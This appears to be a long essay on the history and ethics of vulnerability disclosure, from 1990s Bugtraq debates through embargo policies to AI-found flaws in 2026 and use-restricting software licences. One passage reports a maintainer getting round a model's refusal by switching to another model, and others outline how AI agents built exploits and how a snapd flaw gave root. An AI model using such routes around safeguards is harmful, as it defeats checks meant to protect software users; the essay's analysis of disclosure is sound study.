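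The second point is much harder to establish. If attackers don't know about a flaw, publishing it gives them a new way to attack, and nobody can see what attackers know. Rauch admitted that publication puts dangerous code in the hands of people who may misuse it, and that it is difficult to say what would have happened if a flaw had stayed secret. He had helped found SecurityFocus, which ran Bugtraq, and he was sometimes too optimistic about what open discussion had achieved. In a buffer overrun, for example, a program writes more data than fits in the space set aside for it. Rauch wrote that open discussion had reduced new attacks of this kind from ten a week to a trickle, but researchers were still reporting buffer overruns in 2026.

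### An argument about ready-made attacks

Supporters of full disclosure disagreed about how much to disclose. A group called 8lgm had been posting flaws to Bugtraq along with exploits, which are working attacks, written as scripts. On 29 November 1994, a subscriber called That Whispering Wolf (1994) objected in *Security through obscurity, etc*. He said he supported full disclosure, but thought that scripts "ANY moron could save to a file and execute" went too far. He pointed out that the scripts often didn't make clear what the flaw was.

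He proposed that 8lgm describe each flaw in detail, with extracts from the faulty code. This would let capable administrators check their systems without giving the average person a ready-made attack. He reasoned that anyone who could turn such a description into an exploit probably already knew about the flaw. He was just as annoyed by a recent 8lgm notice that announced a problem without offering a fix or workaround. He preferred that the group go away if it was going to carry on like that, since one CERT was enough.

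Matthews (1994), in the same *Security through obscurity, etc* thread, answered that he would rather have 8lgm than CERT. Another subscriber, jsz, replied that nobody could use a CERT advisory to take over a machine and wipe its files, and that intruders were doing this with 8lgm's advisories. Matthews didn't deny it, but argued that if only the people who write exploits have them, organisations like CERT will find out about them later, from the damage.

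This is only one thread among a handful of people, but it bears on a question that Coleman's Debian developers left open, whether "no one else is hurt" covers harm that strangers do with what you publish. Some of these hackers plainly thought it did. They wanted to keep the information public but remove the part that needed no skill to misuse. Chasin began moderating the list in June 1995, citing "noise", and moderation later kept out credit card numbers and exploits containing hidden malicious code.

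### How publishing flaws made hackers respectable

In the early 1990s, prominent computer scientists compared hiring a hacker to hiring a burglar as a bank guard. By 2002, Microsoft was hiring hackers. Goerzen and Coleman argue that hackers changed their reputation in two ways. They published flaws in the open, where system administrators and academics could see how good the work was, and they learned to describe themselves in terms of hats. A "white hat" looked for flaws in order to get them fixed, a "black hat" used them to break in, and a "grey hat" was somewhere in between. These labels made it easy for employers and journalists to tell hackers apart, and they let a hacker claim to be on the right side without giving up the skills needed to break in.

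Hackers also embarrassed companies on purpose. The L0pht, a group in Boston, released a tool for cracking Windows passwords. Another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, released Back Orifice, which let even people with little skill control somebody else's Windows machine. The argument for releasing it was that Microsoft would otherwise keep ignoring the problem. This argument is fairly uncomfortable, because the people whose machines were at risk had not chosen to take part in the campaign. The campaign does seem to have worked, though slowly. After years of this, Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company brought in hackers to help.

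Many security researchers had also started to use their own names. One told interviewers that he wanted a career in the industry and wanted people to know what he had done. A person known by a legal name has more to lose from a reckless post than one known by a handle, so wanting credit probably encouraged restraint as well as disclosure. Safety from prosecution and steady pay were also attractive, so we shouldn't attribute the change to ethics alone.

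A participant writing on the Shostack + Friends Blog thinks Goerzen and Coleman captured the period very well, apart from one small quibble. But interviews held decades later may favour hackers who benefited from the change, and those who lost out, or thought they had, left a different record.

### Three kinds of critic

Marcus Ranum, who ran the technical side of a security products company, thought that full disclosure rewarded the wrong people. He argued that former intruders were finding new holes and then charging businesses $400 an hour to deal with them. In *the network police blotter* (2000), he proposed a code of ethics for the profession. Its signatories would never distribute attack tools or publish designs for new attacks, and would report any flaw they found to the software's maker first.

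But if a company failed to act responsibly, even Ranum's code called for the researcher to warn its users, while sharing the exploitable details only with the company and other "responsible parties". This is close to what That Whispering Wolf had asked for in 1994, even though Ranum promised to attack full disclosure itself in his next column.

Microsoft made its own case in October 2001, when Scott Culp, one of its security managers, published an essay against publishing instructions for attacks, which he called information anarchy. The complaint had merit, as jsz's remarks about 8lgm suggest, but Microsoft had a record of denying flaws. *Edwards analyses Culp essay on information anarchy* (2001) records one cautious reaction, that Microsoft's new security programme should help but would take time to get going, and that a new consensus was perhaps premature.

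Microsoft then went further and drew some of the largest security firms into an agreement. *It's Time to be Responsible* (Morgenstern, Parker and Hardy, 2002) describes its terms. The firms paid an annual fee, received licences and source code, and reported flaws in Microsoft's products only to Microsoft, which decided whether and when to fix them. Morgenstern, Parker and Hardy ran a small security firm, so they had commercial reasons to dislike the arrangement, but their objection that outsiders might never learn a flaw had existed is still a good one. They complained that Microsoft had kept one flaw in Windows XP secret for almost two months, when users could have protected themselves with a firewall.

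Some hackers also opposed publication, as Goerzen describes in an essay for Slayton, Muller and colleagues' *The Practices and Politics of Cybersecurity Expertise* (2024). In early 2001 an Icelandic hacking group set up a website for what it called the Anti-Security Movement, which wanted hackers to stop publishing flaws altogether. The movement argued in its manifesto that every exploit posted to Bugtraq let children around the world attack unprepared administrators. Other contributors complained that the security industry got rich on fear and on hackers' unpaid work, or that people posted exploits without their authors' consent. One argued that a perfectly secure internet would amount to a police state, because nobody could resist the people who ran it.

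Keeping a flaw secret also let the people who knew about it go on using it. Digit, a member of the Icelandic group, admitted in 2003 that this had been the real motive and that the talk of greater security had been a cover. Other supporters may have meant what they wrote. In 2002 some hackers took the campaign further under the name Project Mayhem, breaking into white hats' accounts and publishing their emails.

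The anti-security movement shows that hackers can be willing to withhold information when they are the ones who keep it. It also shows that secrecy is not always a sign of concern for safety. Ranum, Microsoft and the anti-security hackers all wanted less published, but Ranum wanted fewer attacks, Microsoft wanted control over news about its products, and at least some of the hackers wanted to keep breaking into systems.

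### The compromise

By 2001 some of the best-known supporters of full disclosure were working with companies and officials on rules for delaying publication. They included Elias Levy, who had moderated Bugtraq, Chris Wysopal of the L0pht, and Jeff Forristal, known as rain forest puppy, who had published his own policy, RFPolicy, in 2000. Rauch had already written that Bugtraq always encouraged people to notify the maker before posting.

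By October 2000, hackers had accepted a delay before publishing flaws, and CERT/CC, which they used to mock for its secrecy, had agreed to publish them by a deadline. That month it told Bugtraq's subscribers that it would now publish the flaws it received 45 days after the first report, even if the maker had not fixed them, with exceptions for extenuating circumstances such as attacks already under way (CERT/CC, 2000). *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches* (Luening, 2000) reported this as an ultimatum to software companies. CERT/CC still refused to publish exploits, according to Government Technology.

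The procedure that came out of this varies in its details but usually goes like this:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to whoever maintains the software, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
2. The maintainer acknowledges the report. CERT/CC counts silence, bad faith and denial among the reasons for publishing early.
3. The two sides know from the outset when the details will come out. Some finders negotiate the date, while others have a standing policy and simply announce it.
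4. The maintainer writes and tests a fix, or patch. A coordinator may help, and may warn other companies whose products contain the same code.
5. The finder or coordinator publishes the flaw, usually once the patch is out, and otherwise at the deadline.
6. The published notice credits the finder.

The embargo is the period of secrecy between the first step and the fifth. Three sets of rules show how much its terms can differ. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still uses the 45-day period set in 2000. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* governs linux-distros, a private mailing list for the teams that package Linux for users. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* covers a Google team that looks for flaws in both Google's software and other companies'.

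| Rules | Longest normal embargo | If no fix is ready | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Publishes anyway, with some exceptions | Declined to publish them in 2000 |
| Openwall (linux-distros) | 14 days, preferably under 7 | The finder must still publish | The finder may publish, delay or withhold them |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, or 7 if attackers are already using the flaw | Publishes, after up to 14 extra days (3 if under attack) if a fix is close | Publishes demonstrations, seldom complete attacks |

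The fourteen-day limit is shorter than the ninety-day one because the distributions need only enough time to package and test a fix. Openwall asks finders to approach the software's developers first, so that a fix exists before they report the flaw to the list. In the episode that Morgenstern and colleagues recount, their firm had given one Linux company, SuSE, time to repair a flaw in a shared library. Another researcher found the same flaw and told Red Hat, which published before SuSE and the others had patches. A shared list with a single publication date makes such accidents less likely.

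Openwall also restricts who may join its private list. A distribution needs a public record, at least a year long, of fixing security problems promptly. Someone already on the list, or long active in the public discussions, has to vouch for its representative, and members of a public list discuss each application. Members may share a secret only with colleagues who need it to prepare a fix, and they may not release that fix early, even without explaining it. AI companies that vet their users ask for something similar, but Openwall vets people by work that anyone can look up, which is roughly how hackers have long thought they should judge one another.

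The last column of the table shows that the argument of 1994 never quite ended. Openwall used to require finders who had shared an exploit with the linux-distros list to publish it within seven days of announcing the flaw. In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, Solar Designer (2023) announced that he had relaxed this rule, and finders may now leave the exploit unpublished. They must still describe the flaw well enough for outsiders to fix it, which is more or less what That Whispering Wolf wanted.

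Project Zero has changed its disclosure terms several times. It added the 14-day grace period in 2015, after publishing flaws in Apple's and Microsoft's products that the companies had not fixed in time (MacRumors, *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy*, 2015). In 2020 it tried publishing on day 90 even when the fix came early. Tim Willis (2021), who works there, explains that companies disliked having the details published before most users had installed the patch. Since 2021 the team has therefore waited 30 days after an on-time fix before publishing the details.

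In July 2025 Project Zero began to announce, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product it was in and when the deadline would expire. Willis (2025) explains that a chip maker may have a fix ready while the phone makers that use its chips don't know they need one, and an early notice prompts them to ask for it. The notice contains no technical details, and Willis maintains that it does not help attackers, since everyone knows that complicated software has flaws. Project Zero's deadline was still 90 days in November 2026. Other projects have shortened theirs, including GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux and went from 90 days to 30 as AI-generated reports piled up.

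### One flaw, from report to publication

In March 2026 Linux distributions dealt with a flaw in snapd, which installs and runs applications on Ubuntu. Snapd keeps temporary files in a private folder, and Ubuntu's automatic cleanup of old temporary files could delete that folder. An attacker with an ordinary account on the machine could wait for the deletion, create a new folder in its place, and use it to gain complete control of the machine.

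The report of the snapd flaw reached linux-distros at 11:08 UTC on Thursday 12 March, according to Openwall's log (2026). It proposed publication at 14:00 UTC on Tuesday 17 March. Until then, recipients could use the information for almost nothing except preparing fixes. GCVE's *CVE-2026-3888* (2026), a public record of the flaw, gives the same time for its publication, lists a repaired version of snapd, and credits the security company Qualys with the discovery.

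Qualys posted the full account to the public list at 19:33 the same day. *snap-confine + systemd-tmpfiles = root (CVE-2026-3888)* (2026) explains how to exploit the flaw on two versions of Ubuntu. The embargo on the private list had lasted 5.35 days.

Qualys publishes responsibly, but according to Goerzen, members of the underground hacking group ADM founded it in 1999, and the Anti-Security Movement's website listed ADM among its supporters. It is unclear how many of ADM's members agreed with the movement.

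The snapd embargo was fairly typical. Openwall's log covers 139 reports from January to October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.73 days. For the first seven months of 2025, Openwall (2025) recorded 44 reports and a median of 7.01 days. People sometimes break the fourteen-day limit, and in 2026 a few reports took more than a month to reach the public list. Some of these delays overstate how long the flaw stayed secret. A flaw in the text editor sed, for instance, was public elsewhere after eleven days, but the notice took thirty-two days to reach the list.

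### Do deadlines make companies faster?

The main practical argument for the deadline is that companies fix flaws sooner when they know the details will be published. Google Project Zero (2019, updated 2025) supports this with its own experience. For over a decade before the team existed, its researchers let companies choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never arrived. Under the deadline, companies had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws the team counted by July 2025. Google had extended the deadline in only ten cases, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of processors.

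Of the 1,927 flaws reported since the grace period began in February 2015, companies fixed 1,629 within 90 days. They fixed 238 of the remaining 298 in the next two weeks. The approaching publication is the obvious explanation for this rush, though some of these companies may have had a monthly update due.

Deadlines seem to get companies to finish patches on time but not early. The 2020 experiment was meant to reward speed, since a company that patched on day 30 gave its users 60 days to install the fix before the details were published. Willis reports no significant change in how long companies took.

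We should treat this evidence with some care because it comes from the team whose policy it supports, and it has no comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline. Companies also spent much more on security over the same years, for reasons that had little to do with Project Zero. The team concedes that some companies deal with its reports at the expense of reports that carry no deadline, so part of the gain may come from companies moving its reports ahead of others. If so, each researcher would still have good reason to set a deadline, but the public would benefit less than the figures suggest.

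Google applies the deadline rule to its own products. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page, as updated on 3 November 2026, listed six flaws that were past their deadline and still unfixed. Five were in Android or Pixel phones.

### Why the restraint lasted

A company could ask a researcher to delay publication but could not veto it, so a hacker who distrusted Microsoft could still follow the procedure. Arrangements that gave the company the final decision worked less well. Google's researchers abandoned one after a decade of slow fixes, and Morgenstern and colleagues warned that firms joining Microsoft's would lose their contacts in the underground. The voluntary review of cryptography papers in 1981 had also left the final decision with authors, and people who disliked secrecy cooperated with it too.

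The wait was also short, and everyone knew in advance when it would end, so it was only a small compromise for people who believe that information should be free. Such limits can end up longer than planned. When Project Zero added its 30 days in 2021, Willis expected to shorten the whole timetable as early as the following year, and that has not happened. But the dates are public, so anyone can notice this and complain.

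Researchers who delayed publication could also still get credit. Levy's hackers at MIT posted their best routines where others could admire them, and a researcher who waits for a patch can still do this. CERT/CC names the finder unless the finder prefers otherwise. Publishing a flaw under their own name became a way for researchers to get a job, and later some companies also paid for reports. The anti-security hackers offered nothing comparable. They asked people to keep their best work within a small circle indefinitely, for the sake of an underground that many members were already leaving for paid work.

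Delaying publication was easier because a patch makes most of the secret harmless. Once enough people have installed it, publishing the flaw teaches other programmers something and does users little harm, so the secrecy has a natural end date. A method for making a pathogen has no such date, and a model's weights may not have one either. The history of disclosure is therefore good evidence that hackers will accept a delay they control, but not that they would accept a permanent refusal.

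## Embargoes when AI can find the same flaws

An embargo on a security flaw protects users only while attackers are unlikely to find the flaw on their own. During the wait, people unknowingly keep running faulty software. Researchers accept this because publishing before a fix exists would tell many more attackers about the flaw. But if attackers will find it next week anyway, a long wait mostly gives them more time to exploit the flaw. The right length for an embargo depends on rediscovery, which is when someone independently finds a flaw that somebody else already knows about.

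Two teams can find the same flaw at almost the same time, even when the flaw is years old. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about three years until two teams found it within days of each other in 2014. Before 2017, hardly anyone had measured how often this happens.

### Two estimates from 2017

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected 2,679 records of flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that 12.7% had reports from at least two separate parties. The share was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone system, but only 3.5% for OpenSSL, where the sample was just 57 flaws. They had first published higher figures for Chrome and Firefox, but lowered them after finding that some of Chrome's apparent duplicates came from Google's automated testing or from one person reporting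 the same flaw twice.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, found a much lower figure. It examined 207 exploits that a private group had built and mostly kept secret between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders found and published 5.76% of the flaws in such a stockpile in a typical year, and 0.87% in a typical 90 days. Over the full fourteen years, the total was about 40%.

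RAND studied flaws that skilled people had chosen and turned into working attacks, mostly in closed products such as Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to the makers of open-source software. These flaws cover a wider range and may be easier to find. RAND also asked how often the public finds a flaw that one secretive group already knows about, while Herr and colleagues asked how often any two reporters find the same flaw.

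Some of the gap also comes from how the rates were calculated. RAND's 5.76% is a median across yearly periods, for a stockpile that included exploits whose fate was uncertain. In a separate analysis of the 127 exploits with clear histories, Ablon and Bogart estimated that a flaw stays out of public view for 6.9 years on average. If flaws become public at a constant rate, that is about 13.5% a year, close to what Herr and colleagues found. Using the smaller sample probably raises the rate somewhat, but the difference between the two studies is smaller than it appears from their headline figures.

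Both probably miss some rediscoveries, because criminals who find a flaw do not usually report it, and honest researchers have little reason to report one once a patch is out.

### What the rates mean for a ninety-day wait

Suppose that other people find a share p of all flaws within a year, at a constant rate. The chance that a given flaw escapes them for the whole year is 1 − p, and the chance that it escapes them for 90 days is (1 − p)^(90/365). So the chance that someone else finds it within 90 days is:

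1 − (1 − p)^(90/365)

This comes to 1.4% at RAND's rate of about 5.7% a year, and 3.9% at 15% a year. The table adds shorter embargoes and a third rate, at which others find half of all flaws within 30 days. That rate illustrates what very capable AI could do, and nobody has measured it.

| Assumed rate of rediscovery | Within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% in a year | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
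| 15% in a year | 0.3% | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| 50% in 30 days (illustration) | 15% | 50% | 87.5% |

At the first two rates, a finder who waited 90 days for a tested fix took only a small risk that someone else would find the flaw in the meantime. At the illustrative rate, someone else would almost certainly find it within those 90 days, though usually not within a one-week embargo.

Even in 2017, rediscoveries were concentrated soon after the first report, with more than 60% of those in Chrome and Android coming within a month. At a constant rate, Android's 21.9% a year would mean about 6% after 90 days, but Herr and colleagues found 20.2% after three months. Part of this early clustering may be an artefact, because people stop reporting a flaw once a patch appears. Still, the formula probably makes the first few weeks look safer than they were. Even on the Android figures, about four flaws in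 five went three months without a second report, so the usual 90-day deadline was a reasonable risk.

### Many finders with the same tools

By spring 2026, people who received reports of flaws had begun to doubt that bet. Many of the reports now came from researchers using large language models (LLMs). Stanley (2026) coordinates reports for large open-source projects, which allowed embargoes of up to 90 days. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an April thread on a public security mailing list, he wrote that their processes were "bursting at the seams". He was tempted to assume that anyone could find what an LLM had found, and to stop handling such flaws in secret.

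Lang said in the same *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* thread that his team at Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, was receiving reports of the same flaw from several independent groups using LLMs, all within the embargo period. Willy Tarreau, a Linux developer, concluded that embargoes now worked against security, because users stayed exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. Allard (2026) replied that this had always been true. By May, Coopersmith (2026), who works at Oracle, could list maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three widely used internet name servers who seemed to agree with Stanley.

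That month Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) quotes this remark and reports that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly seventy.

Anthropic, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), also reports more rediscovery as models improve. But none of these accounts gives a rate we could put into the formula. Maintainers are more likely to notice a flaw reported five times than one reported once, and more reports will produce more duplicates even if each flaw is as hard to find as before. Still, the accounts come from people at rival organisations who had little reason to coordinate their complaints,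 so rediscovery has very probably risen, though we don't know by how much.

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, describes the old arrangement as a trade. A maintainer may ignore ordinary complaints about free software, but a researcher who reported a flaw privately gave the project valuable insight and time to fix it before attackers learned of it. In return, the project owed the researcher a quick answer and public credit.

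Valsorda thinks a private vulnerability report is now worth little, either as a finding or as a secret kept from attackers. In Valsorda's view, LLMs are as good as almost any security researcher, and both maintainers and attackers can run them. The difficult part is working out which findings are real, and a stranger's report helps with that no more than a model's raw output does. Attackers can also use a model to find the flaw before it is announced. A few days before the essay, Valsorda had argued that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was going too far by refusing all security reports for a month. By the end of the essay, Valsorda could no longer argue that answering such reports was the best way to protect users.

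The claim that anyone can get the same results is the argument's weak point. In a footnote, Valsorda concedes that openly available models are one to three months behind the best ones. A flaw that only the newest model can find, or that takes a lot of expensive computing to find, could stay secret for about that long, which is more than enough time for a short embargo.

### When the fix gives the flaw away

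Attackers can also learn of a flaw from the people repairing it. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor and a core maintainer of the OCaml programming language, shared a fix for an OCaml web library so that others could discuss it. Normally, a release would have followed within a week or two. According to his account, quoted in Willison (2026), strangers' machines were testing his website for the flaw within about ten minutes. Madhavapeddy took this as a sign that automated systems were monitoring public code.

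Madhavapeddy then tried it himself, and his AI agents found a way to exploit the flaw knowing only roughly what it concerned. He concluded that a rumour of a bug was now enough to find an exploit, which "throws security embargoes out the window" (Madhavapeddy, 2026). Bruce Schneier, who had helped measure rediscovery in 2017, passed the warning on in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026).

This is one maintainer's experience with one library, and it differs from rediscovery because Madhavapeddy's agents had a hint and whoever tested his website had probably seen the fix. Lang's groups found the same flaw with no hint, so keeping quiet would not have stopped them. Madhavapeddy's case mainly supports keeping the fix private until users can install it, which would mean more secrecy for a shorter time. Project Zero's early notices leave out all technical details, so they contain less information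 than his agents had, though they look a little riskier than they did in 2025.

People could already find embargoed flaws without AI. In May 2026, a Linux flaw was under embargo, but its fix was already in the public code, with no mention of security. One person posted a link to the change, and another worked out what it was for and published an exploit on 7 May, five days before the embargo was due to end. Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, uses the episode to explain why embargoes break when an open-source project is involved. Such projects have always had this problem, and AI lets far more people check every change for undisclosed security fixes.

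*Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes the Linux kernel maintainers' rules for flaws found with AI's help. The finder must treat such a flaw as public from the start, because several researchers tend to find the same one within a single day. The finder posts the fix on the public lists, where other developers and automated systems can test it, but leaves out how to exploit the flaw and sends the code that triggers it only to the maintainers. For any other flaw, the usual limit on secrecy is seven days.

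That Whispering Wolf proposed nearly the same division in 1994, assuming that only people who already knew of a flaw could build an attack from its description. Madhavapeddy's experiment undermines that assumption, since an agent can now build the attack for someone with neither the skill nor prior knowledge of the flaw. The kernel's rule gets fixes tested and merged faster, but holding back the attack code delays attackers less than it would have in 1994.

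### Why some people still defend embargoes

Red Hat took the opposing side in October 2026, when Fox (2026) argued in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI "cannot trump" the need for a process driven by people and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), a Spanish text with the same title, explains that after a flaw is found, experts still have to confirm it, judge how serious it is, write a reliable fix and tell operators what to do. They can't coordinate that work across many organisations unless they trust one another.

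Red Hat calls trust "the currency of an embargo" in its rules, which require immediate publication if the secret leaks. Trust is a good reason for people who share a secret to keep it, but it has little bearing on strangers who find the flaw themselves. Lang, who was seeing that happen, works for Red Hat. The company also makes money by delivering tested fixes to customers, so it has a commercial interest in early notice.

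Some hackers defend embargoes just as firmly. In November 2026, the security company that employs Space Rogue, a veteran of the L0pht, got a day's warning of a serious flaw and prepared protections for its customers. Another company then published about six hours early, before the patch was out. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026) accused that company of chasing clicks. He admits that vendors delay and that the process often goes wrong, but he regards an embargo as a promise among people trying to solve a problem before criminals exploit it. The other company broke the embargo because it wanted to be first, although the wish for credit usually gives people a reason to respect such limits.

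Embargoes are also hard to do without when a flaw affects many products at once. In August 2026 the security company Wiz used AI models to find serious flaws in PHP, the language behind WordPress and much of the web. According to the timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces, Wiz reported them on 24 August, PHP's developers acknowledged the reports on 21 September, and patches came out on 21 October. A strict 30-day deadline would have expired on 23 September, two days after PHP's developers first replied. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, expects many more disclosures involving several parties, because AI-assisted researchers are auditing the same foundational code.

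### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has tried to give defenders a head start by restricting the tool as well as the findings. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and vetted researchers early access to Mythos, a new model unusually good at finding flaws. According to Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, the aim was to let them scan and patch important software before attackers had AI that could find the same flaws. The British government, Mozilla and Cloudflare were among those that praised it in the first weeks.

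Glasswing is in effect an embargo on an ability. It protects users only if defenders fix a large share of the flaws they find before comparable models reach everyone else. Valsorda estimates that those models may take only a few months to arrive. Maintainers have struggled to keep up. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Poireault that they now face an influx of genuine findings as well as poor AI reports. He dates the change to the spring of 2026, when Anthropic launched Glasswing and OpenAI followed with programmes of its own.

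Who gets access matters because the people who can find flaws are often not the people who can fix them. Quincy Castro, the security chief of Chainguard, which supplies secured open-source software, told Poireault that banks with access to frontier models had come to the company with flaws they were "not equipped to fix". Madhavapeddy, by contrast, wanted to examine his own library, but the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable blocked his request, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, did what he asked in under a minute. An attacker could have switched models too, so the restriction would not have delayed one for long.

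Maintainers can now apply to Anthropic for free scans of their code, six months of free access to Claude, and a programme that relaxes the safeguards for legitimate defensive work. This answers part of the complaint, but a company still decides who qualifies. Openwall also vets the members of its private list, but it judges them by their public record, a standard Madhavapeddy would easily have met.

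### Shorter embargoes and faster repairs

Anthropic has also shortened its own embargoes. For flaws it reports from January 2027, it will publish after 30 days if they are serious and 45 days otherwise, instead of 90. It says the old limit was based on the assumptions that repairs are slow and rediscovery is rare, and that neither holds any more. It will still negotiate longer embargoes for flaws that take longer to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure. Anthropic did not always enforce the old deadline. It was still holding some serious reports past 90 days, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30.

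In October curl's maintainers went further and moved all reports of low and medium severity to their public tracker. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) approves, mostly for the maintainers' sake, because a volunteer working under an embargo can't use the public code repository, the automated tests or the usual reviewers, and has to remember who knows what about each flaw. He concedes that a critical flaw left in public for months might help attackers, and calls his forecasts speculation.

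Some older evidence supports treating lesser flaws this way. Herr and colleagues cite figures from Bugcrowd, which runs reward schemes for finding flaws. Its researchers rediscovered the most severe flaws 16.9% of the time, but those in the next two grades 28.1% and 25.8% of the time. Secrecy therefore lasted better for the most severe flaws, where it matters most. These figures predate today's AI, and the pattern may have changed since.

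The evidence supports shortening most embargoes but not abandoning them. If other people found half of all flaws within 30 days, cutting an embargo from 90 days to seven would reduce the chance of rediscovery from 87.5% to 15%, and distributors would still have a few days to prepare. Dropping the embargo would remove the remaining 15% but reveal the flaw to every attacker before anyone had a patch. That can be worth it for minor flaws, or for one that several people have already reported. It would be reckless for something like the PHP flaws, and even more so for the cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies withheld in December 2026, because the affected cryptography will take many months to replace.

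A shorter deadline helps users only if someone can write, test and release the fix in time, so the strongest case is for putting more effort into repair. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot project in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six open-source projects. In mid-2026, companies and foundations announced at least five schemes to speed up repairs. One of them, Red Hat and IBM's Lightwell, had dealt with 400 flaws by October, according to *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026).

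Maintainers also have to release a fix after writing it. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, looked for projects that had fixed a flaw in their main code but never carried the fix into the version people install. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he says he found thousands of such gaps. The maintainers mostly knew they were fixing a security flaw, and anyone could read the fix. An attacker can learn from it before users receive it.

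## Software licences that forbid harmful uses

Many hackers came to accept embargoes on disclosing security flaws, but free-software organisations have almost always rejected licences that restrict use, even when other hackers wrote the restrictions and the forbidden uses were plainly bad.

### Freedom zero and the Open Source Definition

The free-software movement rejects use restrictions because of freedom zero, the principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit organisation founded in 1998, rejects them because they violate its Open Source Definition, a ten-point standard for licences that grew out of Debian's guidelines for its own software. Point five bars discrimination against persons or groups, so a licence can't exclude the police or the staff of an oil company. Point six bars discrimination against "fields of endeavor", meaning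 kinds of work, so a licence can't exclude weapons design or animal experiments.

Debian, the Apache Software Foundation and some code-hosting websites accept only licences that meet these standards or similar ones. A programmer who adds a use restriction may therefore lose both free hosting and many potential users.

Stallman, in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* (2012), defends freedom zero by pointing out that people disagree about ethics. He supports medical experiments on animals, so he would reject a clause proposed by the animal-rights group PETA against causing pain to vertebrates. He isn't a pacifist, so he would also reject a ban on military use. He expects that if free operating systems accepted such clauses, people would add many others, such as one that lets a program process any vegetable except spinach. Users would then have to check the licence of every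 component, including hundreds they never see, and most would go back to proprietary software.

Differing clauses would be a real problem for an operating system, which thousands of people assemble from one another's work. A standard list of forbidden uses that most authors adopted would cause far less trouble. The problem also matters less for AI models, because a user typically runs one or two of them rather than hundreds. But people build new models by retraining old ones, and each developer in the chain may add terms, so the conflict could return on a smaller scale.

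Stallman also thinks that use restrictions would fail to stop the worst users. Authors enforce licences through the courts, and a state that tortures people will find a legal excuse. American courts have dismissed torture victims' lawsuits on grounds of national security, and he expects they would dismiss a programmer's licence claim too. To enforce a restriction against private users, an author would have to stretch copyright law, which mostly governs copying a program, not running it.

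Stallman is probably right about governments, but companies are different because their lawyers often tell them to obey terms that a court might not uphold. His own licence for keeping shared source code open, the GNU General Public License (GPL), also depends heavily on voluntary compliance, and he doesn't think it useless. His movement would object to use restrictions even if they had no legal force. The GNU Project's *Various Licenses and Comments about Them* says one university's limits on running its software are probably unenforceable in the United States, but calls "even asserting them" outrageous.

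The objection in principle is that software authors should not control how people use their programs. Stallman compares a program to a pen. Someone may use a pen to write an order to torture a dissident, but Stallman doesn't want pen makers to control what people write. The comparison works well for a text editor, which contributes nothing to the orders people type in it, but less well for an AI model that could supply most of the skill needed to attack a power grid.

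Stallman does let authors choose which features to write, and he says they have no obligation to write any that lend themselves to activities they disapprove of. The GNU Project's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* adds that someone who writes a program and uses it privately does no wrong to others. A developer who accepted these views could keep a dangerous model private, or train a dangerous ability out of it before release, but could not release it with conditions on its use. Free-software ethics therefore conflicts less with withholding weights than Levy's "All information should be free" does. It does not support a company that keeps the weights and sells access, because Stallman separately objects to people doing their computing on a server they can't control.

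### A human-rights licence from the Cult of the Dead Cow

The Cult of the Dead Cow, the group behind Back Orifice, was an unlikely group to restrict how people used software. In November 2002 its offshoot Hacktivismo, which made anti-censorship tools, published the Hacktivismo Enhanced-Source Software License Agreement. The licence forbade using the software to violate human rights, monitor individuals or censor published information. Governments and institutions with a practice of violating human rights could not use it at all. Programmers could change the software but could not add spyware or weaken its encryption.

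Hacktivismo accepted that American copyright law gives authors no exclusive right over the running of a program, so it relied on contract law as well. Anyone who used the software agreed to the licence's terms. A government that used it also gave up its immunity and agreed that people could sue it in other countries' courts. *Hackers Fight Censorship, Human Rights Violations* (Fisher, 2002) reported that ordinary users could bring such cases too.

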